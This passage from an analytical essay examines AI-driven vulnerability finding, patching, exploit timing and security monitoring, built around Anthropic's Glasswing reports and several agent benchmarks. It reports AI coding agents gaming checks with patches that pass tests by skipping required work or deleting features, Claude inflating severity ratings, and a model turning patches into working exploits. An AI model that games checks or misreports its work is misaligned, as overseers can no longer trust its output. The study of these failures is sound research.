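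Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average covers only flaws already fixed, so it probably understates how long the rest will take. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows before publication. Anthropic was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had released without announcing them. The reports were also adding work for people who already had too much to do.

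The first reason has weakened. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, keeps a copy of Anthropic's public count from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count on its disclosure dashboard. Both counts include flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

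Over those five months, the share of reported findings that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent. But Anthropic counted 3,491 new reports and 532 new patches, so the number of unpatched findings roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Some of these are false alarms, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check.

The backlog of candidate flaws awaiting review before they reach maintainers is even longer. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report.

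Anthropic responded by letting maintainers do more of the checking. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for projects that ask for them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. This shortens Anthropic's queue, but maintainers who were already short of time must now sort real flaws from false alarms themselves.

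### What the critics dispute

The security company VulnCheck has followed the project since April. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Fifteen of the fixed flaws were new since September.

According to *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, while the count of 217 covers only entries marked as fixed in the ledger. The larger count rose from 421 in September to 629 in November, so the figure of 15 reflects slow record-keeping more than a halt in repairs. Even by the larger count, seven out of eight reported findings have no patch.

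Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, makes better-supported claims about the records themselves. He found 70 public flaw identifiers in one of Anthropic's lists and 82 in another. He also found 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them, which suggests that some reports came too late to be useful.

However, Garrity may have been wrong to treat the 1,654 duplicates among the ledger's 7,349 entries as a sign that other people found the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and puts already known flaws in a separate category. If he was wrong, then in more than a fifth of the entries Claude was reporting the same flaw again.

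Claude's severity ratings were too high. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Inflated ratings make it harder for a maintainer with many reports and little time to choose which flaws to fix first.

Anthropic also reports that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real. KIberblick points out that this covers only the 17 percent of candidates that outside firms have checked, and that it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, assessed 25 of 34 later reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were of low severity. A security firm may accept a bug as real even when the maintainer knows that no attacker could reach it. Results also vary by project, and the maintainer of radare2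 found no false alarms in his reports.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Withholding the details of unpatched flaws is normal, because attackers could use them. For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that the details haven't changed. But a fingerprint can't show that a secret finding is a real flaw, so Schneier's objection about trust still applies to most of the total.

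KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post with an advertisement. Anthropic has an interest in the opposite conclusion. Both companies agree that finding flaws has outpaced fixing them.

### Owners who fix their own code

Companies that control their own software have handled much larger batches. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Claude Security users patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

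Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. A company can tell its engineers to fix its own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive private reports from strangers. The companies' successes show that an organization with enough engineers can repair hundreds of flaws at once, which suggests that staffing is a large part of the problem. These results can't be compared directly with Glasswing's 12 percent, because they don't include the number of findings the companies left unfixed.

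Evidence from outside help supports the same conclusion. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits, a security company, assigned dozens of its engineers to work with open-source maintainers, using OpenAI's models. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes to 19 projects. KIberblick runs a much smaller search. It checks every finding and attaches evidence that others can reproduce before it contacts a maintainer. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80 percent of its 120 reports, though such a small program may also have chosen easier projects.

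The Atlantic Council notes that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies funded $12.5 million in grants in March to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws. In August, TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering another $35 million in credits for open-source security. Grants can pay for a maintainer's time, but credits pay for computing, so they help only to the extent that AI can do the maintainer's work.

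### What AI can repair alone

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, competing systems had to work without human help to find and patch flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43.

The winning team later gave the final's 63 flaws to ordinary coding agents, along with an input that triggered each crash. According to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), an agent using a 2025 model repaired 33 correctly, and the best agents of February 2026 repaired about 45. The team read all 630 patches by hand. About a fifth of the best agent's patches passed every automatic check but were wrong. Some stopped the crash by skipping work the program was supposed to do.

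In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 213 flaws in 32 projects. They chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent had to trace the crash back to its cause. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' own, which suggests that the models remembered them.

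Shen and colleagues tested each patch with many variations of the crashing input and compared the patched program's behavior on normal inputs with that of a correct repair. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97 percent of cases but properly repaired the flaw in only 59 percent. In about half of its failures, it added a check near the crash but left the cause in place, so other inputs could still trigger the flaw.

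The gap between 97 and 59 percent limits what extra copies can add. If an operator has ten copies each write a patch and keeps one that stops the original crash, the choice is almost random, because nearly every patch passes that test. The chance that the chosen patch is correct stays near 61 percent, even with a thousand copies.

If the tries were independent and the check were perfect, three copies that each succeed 59 percent of the time would produce at least one correct patch 93 percent of the time. The real figure would be lower because some flaws are too hard for every agent. Shen and colleagues tested eleven agents, and 67 of the 213 flaws went unsolved by all of them, so even always picking the right patch from the eleven would have repaired only 69 percent. Longer runs also helped little, as raising the limit from $5 to $25 per flaw lifted the best agent's success rate from 59.2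 to 61.5 percent.

A better selection method recovers some of the loss. Team Atlanta had a model compare patches from several agents and select one, and the selected patches matched or beat those of the best single agent. Three candidates were usually enough, and adding more did not reliably help.

Repairs that span several parts of a program are harder still. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, 1Password researchers Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write thousands of patches for six recent flaws that need such repairs. 1Password summarizes the results in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Only 26 percent of the patches fixed the flaw cleanly, and another 20 percent fixed it but changed how the program behaved. Accurate guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 31 percent,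 while wrong guidance cut it to 15 percent. Each attempt cost only $2 to $3, not counting the cost of confirming that the patch works.

The two AI models also graded the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) criticizes this grading, arguing that by the paper's own account it missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If that is right, the 26 percent figure is unreliable and the true share may be lower. Feedback after publication suggested that the study's restrictions had held the agents back. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in either study, so current agents probably do better.

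In its reply to 1Password, Anthropic said that AI now writes patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended running the patched program instead of only reading the code, and having experts make the final decision. OpenAI's low rollback rate came from a similar process, in which agents tested patches against running services and people reviewed the important changes.

### Proof as a test of repair

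Formal verification is a stronger check than testing because it covers every input within the proof's stated limits, not only the inputs somebody tried. Engineers state a property mathematically, such as "no input makes this program read outside its memory", and then prove that the program has it. Separate software, called a proof checker, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

This used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*).

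A proof makes defense a checkable task. An agent that has written an ordinary patch can't be sure that no other input triggers the flaw, but an agent writing a proof can use a checker to learn whether it has succeeded, much as an attacker learns whether a password works by trying it. An operator can therefore run many copies of the agent on one proof and keep the first version that passes. Thousands of wrong attempts use computing power but create no extra work for reviewers.

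People still have to choose what to prove. In PatchBench, one agent stopped a crash by deleting the feature that contained it. The patched program might well be provably memory-safe, since the faulty code is gone. To rule out that repair, someone would also have to specify what the feature should do. Logic bugs pose the same problem, because nobody can prove that a program follows an unstated rule.

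The new proofs also have limits. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size and programs that run one task at a time. When developers change the code, they have to recheck the proof and possibly repair it, though agents can divide that work across many libraries.

### Flaws that defenders know about and haven't fixed

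The backlog changes the result of the zero-day model. In the earlier example of a program with 1,000 flaws, defenders who had found 900 left an attacker with nine of its 90 finds. That assumed they had fixed everything they found. If they have fixed only 50, the number is:

usable flaws = 90 × (1,000 − 50) / 1,000 = 85.5

The attacker keeps about 85 flaws instead of 9, even though the defenders know about most of them. If the defenders had fixed 12 percent of their finds, as maintainers have done with Glasswing's reports, the attacker would keep 80. Using more copies to find the last 100 flaws, without fixing them, would still leave the attacker with 85. Fixing the 850 flaws that the defenders already know about would cut that to 9.

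These are upper estimates, because defenders can protect against a known flaw before a patch is ready. They can block requests that match the attack, switch off the vulnerable feature or restrict who can reach it. OpenAI advises organizations to apply and test such protections where patching would disrupt an essential service. If temporary protections covered half of the 850 known but unfixed flaws, the attacker would be left with about 47.

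OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while the security company Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others helped to prepare protections before the flaws became public. Extra AI copies can't remove the time it takes to coordinate that many organizations. A rule that blocks one form of an attack may still miss another, just as a patch that stops one crash may leave the cause in place.

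## Getting fixes onto the machines that need them

A correct, approved patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. The flawed code may run on millions of machines with thousands of owners, each of whom has to act. AI copies can do much of the work between release and installation, but a large part of the delay is waiting.

### From release to installation

Suppose a hospital group with 4,000 computers learns of a patch for its database software. It must first find out which machines run that software and whether they use the feature that contains the flaw. Staff then install the patch on test machines and check that the booking and laboratory systems still work. They next install it on a small group of machines in regular use, watch for faults for a few days, and move on to larger groups. Many machines must restart before the patch takes effect, and some can restart only at night.

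Running many AI copies can considerably speed up the steps before a fix is installed. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect AI to keep a live inventory of an organization's machines by reading system logs and network traffic, and to rule out flaws that don't affect a particular set-up. Copies can also test a hundred applications at once. But if the inventory and tests take six days, and a staged installation that copies can't shorten takes another six, unlimited copies can at best halve the total time.

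The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows why organizations accept delays in installing fixes. The company sent a faulty data file to its security software on Windows computers around the world, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and people had to repair them by hand. The file contained detection rules, not a fix for a flaw, but a bad patch can do the same damage.

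CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the program, but files of this kind went to everyone at once. If the company had sent the file to 1 percent of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and an hour's pause would have been enough to notice the crashes. Other faults take longer to appear. A payroll program, for example, may fail only at the end of the month. Copies can look for such a fault by running the program on a test machine with its clock set forward, but they can't observe in advance how a machine in real use will behave over the next month.

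The right length for the pause depends on the risk of a faulty update and the risk of an attack during the wait. Suppose one update in a thousand would crash every machine it reaches, at a cost of $500 each, and that testing it on a small group for a day would reveal the fault. Waiting a day then saves an average of 50 cents per machine. If a successful attack costs $10,000 per machine, waiting is worthwhile only if a machine's chance of being successfully attacked that day is below one in 20,000. Faster attackers raise that chance, so the best pause gets shorter. Defenders can also shorten it by having AI copies test each update on hundreds of different set-ups, so that fewer faulty updates reach working machines.

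Some equipment can't follow this schedule. Industrial controllers and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows, uptime guarantees, or built-in software that only the manufacturer can change. Manufacturers have stopped supporting other devices, which will never receive a patch. Their owners have to isolate them or buy and install replacements.

### The race that a patch starts

Attackers learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the program's old and new versions to find the mistake the change corrects. They can then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, before every machine has the patch.

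Exploiting a flaw after its patch came out used to be slow work for specialists. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws (cited in Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*).

Xiao and colleagues, at Anthropic, timed how long Claude models took to trigger and exploit the flaws fixed by recent patches. On 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It turned eight into working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. No other model produced more than two. On 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, Mythos Preview triggered 18 flaws within six hours. It built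 eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each.

This work divides almost perfectly among copies, because each patch is a separate task and a test machine shows whether the exploit works. As with the Linux flaws in *Patch-to-PoC*, repeated attempts help with only some of the Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview triggered seven of them in all 50 tries, so one try would have been enough for those.

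The tests make attacks look somewhat easier than they are. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows exploits help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. However, stronger models have appeared since the tests.

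Defenders are much slower, even in favorable cases. Firefox downloads its own updates, yet a median of 19 days passed between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public source code and its release to users. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's machines, and it forces restarts on day 11.

A machine that restarts on day 11 is safe from an exploit that takes 59 days to write. If the exploit takes one day, the machine is exposed for ten. Cutting the attacker's time from a day to an hour adds less than one more day. Attackers have therefore already gained most of the benefit of speed against such a machine, and nearly all of its exposure now comes from the defender's schedule.

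Data from real attacks is harder to interpret. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual summary (Kutscher, 2026), estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attackers on average used a flaw a week before a patch existed. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Installing patches faster can't stop attacks that happen before a patch exists, but it can stop later ones. Help Net Security describes a flaw that at least two groups exploited before there was a patch and three more exploited afterwards.

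*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. Attackers had used about 23 percent of the flaws on its list on or before the day each was published. This median is compatible with Mandiant's figure, which is an average that a few flaws exploited long before their patches can pull below zero. Garrity's list also includes old flaws that attackers took up only recently, which raises the median.

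Attackers are getting faster by both measures. Google's threat researchers also counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher (Greig 2026, *Google*). They attributed the rise more to rapid use of disclosed flaws than to new zero-days. For example, after an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, one group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within seven.

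A patch can also lead attackers to flaws it doesn't fix. Murphy and Stone describe a 2025 patch for SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software. Days later, Chinese state attackers began exploiting a similar, unpatched flaw in the same program.

### Why attackers use so few flaws

The number of recorded flaws has grown much faster than the number that attackers use. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for the year by 13 November 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Garrity found that flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 equaled 1.4 percent of those published in the same months. That share had peaked at 2.7 percent in late 2023, and Cornelißen reports that it was still about 1.4 percent in November. Cisco's security researchers found that publications rose 105 percent in a year while additions to CISA's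 list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

The size of the share depends heavily on which flaws are in the comparison.

| Comparison | Exploited | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws newly known to be exploited, against all published, first half of 2026 | 495 | about 35,000 | 1.4% |
| Flaws published in 2025 and exploited by the end of the year | 422 | more than 40,000 | about 1% |
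| Flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery | 14 | 1,061 | 1.3% |
| Additions to CISA's list in 2025, against flaws with a critical rating | about 240 | 3,996 | 6% |
| Microsoft's October 2026 release, on release day | 1 | 1,415 | 0.07% |

The figure of 422 comes from CyberScoop, a security news site, and the number of critical flaws from Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026). More organizations can now issue official identifiers for flaws, which raises the number published without any change in attacks. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, keeps the two counts separate. Some exploitation is discovered only months or years later, so the share for 2026 may still rise.

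The share may be low because skilled attackers are scarce. In 2025, CISA listed about 240 exploited flaws, while about 4,000 were rated critical. If most critical flaws are worth exploiting, attackers passed up most of them, perhaps because they lacked the time to write exploits. AI copies would remove that limit, and results from Xiao and colleagues suggest that they already can.

The comparison is weak evidence, though. CISA's list includes older and lower-rated flaws, and it is far from complete. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its own list in 2025, which would make the ratio about one to 4.5. A critical rating also reflects how much harm a flaw could do on a machine, but not how many machines run the software or whether an attacker would want anything on them.

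Other evidence suggests that writing exploits wasn't the only obstacle. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws published in 2025, yet attackers used only about 1 percent of that year's flaws before the year ended. This evidence is also imperfect, because much of the public exploit code doesn't work. But in a Microsoft analysis, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws.

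Attackers may already know of enough flaws to exploit. In the first week of September 2026, sensors that record attempted break-ins were still detecting attacks on flaws from 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to Zero Day Clock. An attacker with ten working ways into unpatched machines has little reason to develop an eleventh until those stop working, and would use extra AI copies to reach more victims through the same flaws.

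The share of flaws in use could then stay at 1.4 percent while the number of attacks grew many times over. That fits the attacks Britain's NCSC described in November, in which agents exploited neglected weaknesses and no new ones. It also fits Verizon's annual report on data breaches. According to CyberScoop, the 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, and exploited flaws accounted for 31 percent of known entry routes, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Verizon's data ends in the autumn of 2025, before the strongest hacking models, so AI probably explains little of the rise.

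The low share does help defenders decide what to patch first. If they could tell in advance which flaws attackers would use, they could leave the other 98 percent or so for routine maintenance. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can fully automate the exploit, whether the exploit gives them control of the system, and whether there is evidence that attackers have used the flaw. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four.

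Copies can apply such rules to thousands of flaws and machines at once. But any prediction based on past attacks reflects what human attackers found worth doing. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for a flaw rated "unlikely".

### One patch for every machine

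Defenders have an advantage of scale that doesn't depend on how many AI instances they run. A software maker writes a patch once, however many machines need it. Suppose a patch takes 1,000 hours to write, test and approve, and the program runs on ten million computers that update themselves. That is about a third of a second of work per computer. If an administrator has to spend ten minutes updating each machine, the hospital group alone needs 667 hours for its 4,000 computers.

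Like a patch, an exploit can be copied with no extra work, and one exploit may work on every unpatched machine. But the attacker has to reach each machine separately and may set off an alarm at any of them, while the software maker already has a connection to every machine that accepts its updates.

Better design can remove some delays that adding AI copies can't. Mozilla recently began releasing small Firefox updates about weekly instead of monthly. Microsoft can deliver some urgent Windows fixes without a restart. When software runs on the vendor's own servers, customers have no fixes to install. Xiao and colleagues also suggest rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent memory errors, so that fewer flaws need patches.

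Automatic updates can deliver a mistake to every machine as easily as a fix, which is how CrowdStrike's faulty file spread. Attackers can also take over the update channel, as they did in 2017, when NotPetya first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Staged releases limit the damage from both, so some delay will remain even when updates install automatically.

### Organizations that fall behind

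Many owners don't use automatic updates for everything they run. Thousands of organizations can patch in parallel, but one organization's AI instances can't repair another's machines without permission. Software makers can't do all the patching for them either, because many organizations run old or custom-built programs that nobody else maintains.

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that spend little on security, rely on old software and install patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication. They argue that models of attack and defense are misleading for these organizations, because the models assume that defenders spend more as the danger grows. Like Irregular, they expect cheap attacks to remove the protection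 these organizations have had because attackers were scarce.

Equifax, the American credit agency, failed in this way even though it was large and had a security staff. In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax began patching almost at once and thought it had finished within days, but it missed one application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax didn't shut it down until 30 July. They took the records of about 148 million Americans. AI copies could probably have helped here, because they can divide up the work of finding every machine that runs a given program.

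The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 caused a kind of delay that AI copies inside one organization can't shorten. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a library that protects internet connections, and the fix was simple. But many industrial controllers and network devices contained web software that included OpenSSL, and their owners had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild its product with the new version, test it and release it. That took weeks, and it never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

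Murphy and Stone give several reasons for organizations to improve their security before an attack. Security specialists would be in short supply if many organizations needed them at once. Modernizing old systems can take years, during which further attacks may succeed. And much of the harm falls on customers, whose losses the organization doesn't pay for.

Proposals for organizations include putting one senior official in charge of security, with the power to override other priorities in rare cases. They also include measuring how long critical patches take to reach every affected machine, keeping a complete inventory, using AI tools to review code, and checking a supplier's security record before buying. Measuring patch times would show an organization which delays are useful caution and which are habit.

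They propose that governments let people sue a company that failed to meet a legal minimum of security if an attacker takes their data from it. They concede that this would motivate small firms less, which may not know they could be sued. They suggest subsidized security services, such as audits, for those firms.

Equifax's experience suggests that an audit alone may change little. Years before the attack, an audit of its patching found eight deficiencies and recommended automated patching tools and an accurate inventory of its systems. The company had due dates for these changes but had not made them by the time of the attack.

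## Monitoring systems and investigating attacks

When a patch comes too late, as it did at Equifax, defenders have to detect the intrusion and then investigate it. They monitor logs, which record logins, connections and running programs, and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Starting from the alarm, they trace how the attacker got in, which machines the attacker reached and what was taken.

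Monitoring divides easily among AI instances, because each can read the logs of different machines. An investigation divides less well, because each discovery determines what to look for next. An analyst who finds a suspicious login has to learn which machine it came from before checking what else that machine did.

### Reading the logs

Microsoft processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day, but ordinary software makes the first pass through such data cheaply. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares eleven kinds of attack detection in a simulated company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. One processor core could check about a million events a second against known attack patterns, and every detection method cost less than $0.0003 per million events.

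An attack may leave one faint trace in each of several logs. A copy that reads only login records and another that reads only database records may each see nothing odd. Canale's software linked events that involved the same or connected people, devices and programs. With the same warning signals and a limit of ten false alarms a day, it found 81 percent of these scattered attacks with linking and 62 percent without. Parallel copies therefore need a shared step that combines what they see, although software can do that with little computing too. Canale's simulation is a best case because every system in it keeps complete logs. On real login records from a single source, the same methods found the intruders only once within the alarm limit.

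### Why false alarms limit watching

Suppose a company's machines record 10 million events a day, and five of them belong to an attack. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000 raises 1,000 false alarms a day. If it also flags four of the five attack events, only 4 of its 1,004 alarms are real. At ten minutes each, checking them all takes 167 hours a day, enough work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. To get down to ten false alarms a day, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless event in a million.

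The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls it a main cause of overload among security staff. In one large operation the survey cites, only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were related to real attacks.

Adding copies to a monitoring system can increase the burden of false alarms. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day and one is real. Each copy has a 50 percent chance of recognizing the real one and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, so one copy raises about 100 false alarms. If ten independent copies check every alert and any one can raise the alarm, the chance of catching the attack rises to 99.9 percent, but the number of false alarms rises to about 956, because the first-success formula applies to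 mistakes as well as detections. A failed attempt usually does an attacker little harm, but someone has to spend time on every false alarm.

AI copies can also check the alerts, and then the limit is their accuracy instead of people's hours. In Canale's tests, a language model closed about 90 percent of the false alarms, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the software had detected also disappeared from the analysts' queue. When Canale repeated a run with the model's randomness switched off, the model gave each of the 169 alerts the same verdict as before, so a second identical copy would not have recovered any of the missed attacks.

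A more cautious arrangement missed fewer attacks. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to people, and the model could close the others only when it was very confident. This caught 61 percent of all attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17 percent of attacks whose types Canale had not used to tune the rules. Running more copies of the same system would not fix that.

Attacks can be harder to detect in a larger company. When Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten, one of the better methods found 32 percent of attacks, down from 62 percent, with a limit of ten false alarms a day. A company that large could employ more analysts to check alarms, though, so keeping the same limit probably overstates the loss.

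### Several copies on one alarm

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested whether agents handle alerts better when they put more work into each one. They replayed four days of recorded logs containing a multistage attack and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. Agents using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, could search the logs before passing each alert to a person or dismissing it. The simplest procedure, a single pass with at most three searches, missed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. None of four more elaborate procedures did better.

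One of the four ran three separate investigations and took a majority vote. It used more than five times as many tokens as the single pass and missed 31 more attack alerts. Each of the three investigations also followed a longer procedure than the single pass, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra copies. But voting can lower the detection rate by itself. If each copy independently catches 40 percent of attacks, a majority vote of three will catch only 35 percent. The vote catches more than one copy would only when each copy catches more than half of attacks.

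Treating an alert as an attack when any one of the five procedures flags it catches more attacks. This rule caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88 percent, but it also flagged 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones. The single pass flagged about one harmless alert, judging by its published scores. If one of 10,000 daily alerts were a real attack, the rule would raise about 1,400 false alarms a day.

Tsegai and colleagues got much better results from a team with divided roles. One agent plans the searches and proposes a verdict, and another runs the searches. A third challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a fourth decides or asks for more evidence. This team missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and flagged about 12 harmless ones. It may do worse on other alerts, because Tsegai and colleagues designed it after studying errors on these same ones, and 220 of the 225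 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning. The agents work mostly in turn, so the team is more accurate but doesn't finish sooner.

The single agents' errors help explain why more searching doesn't always help a defender. When a search returned nothing, they tended to take that as a sign that the alert was harmless. One procedure dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when all its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one found something. An attacker whose password fails knows the password is wrong, but a defender whose search finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

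### Following a chain of evidence

Real investigations involve long chains of evidence. *ExCyTIn-Bench*, a test of agents that investigate attacks, spreads its evidence over 57 tables of logs, and agents have to follow links from one table to another. An early mistake can also bias every later step, according to *ProvAgent* (2026).

The exercise that Kassianik and colleagues used, Boss of the SOC (BOTS), gives a rough idea of how far such work can be divided. It is a public training exercise from Splunk, which makes log-search software. The first version covers two attacks on a fictional company, one that defaced its website and one that infected it with ransomware. Of the 31 scored questions, 23 depend on earlier answers, and the longest chain has five questions. If every question took equally long and couldn't be started until the questions it depends on were answered, unlimited copies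 would finish at most 6.2 times faster than one.

That is probably generous, since a real investigator doesn't start with a list of questions. The chain also resembles the sequential tasks on which teams of agents did worse than single agents in Kim and colleagues' study.

### The same agents on attack and defense

Kassianik and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far of how attack and defense respond to extra compute. They ran the same agent framework on the 31 BOTS questions and on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges that require finding a hidden piece of text. On Cybench, agents had a command line and Python. On BOTS, they could also search the company's logs and look up outside information, and they received any earlier answers a question depended on.

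Most runs had a spending limit of $2.10 per task. Kassianik and colleagues ran every task three times and averaged the scores. To see how much the later spending helped, they rescored the finished runs, counting any task that cost more than $0.80 as failed. The table shows each model's gain from spending beyond that point, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 to full budget | Attack gain | Defense score, $0.80 to full budget | Defense gain |
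|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% to 93.9% | 2.6 (0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 2.6 (0 to 6.0) | 74.1% to 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% to 43.9% | 0 | 73.8% to 77.8% | 4.0 (0 to 9.6) |

They also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on the defensive questions with the limit doubled from $2.10 to $4.20, and its score rose from 73.0 to 73.9 percent.

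Their explanation is that extra money spent on a hacking challenge lets the agent explore more and gives it more chances to recover from a false start. On an investigation, the money often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the key piece of evidence. The number of tool calls fits this account. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best defensive score with 603 calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored about 21 points lower. By contrast, DeepSeek was still solving new hacking challenges after 800 calls on a single task.

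### How well the comparison holds up

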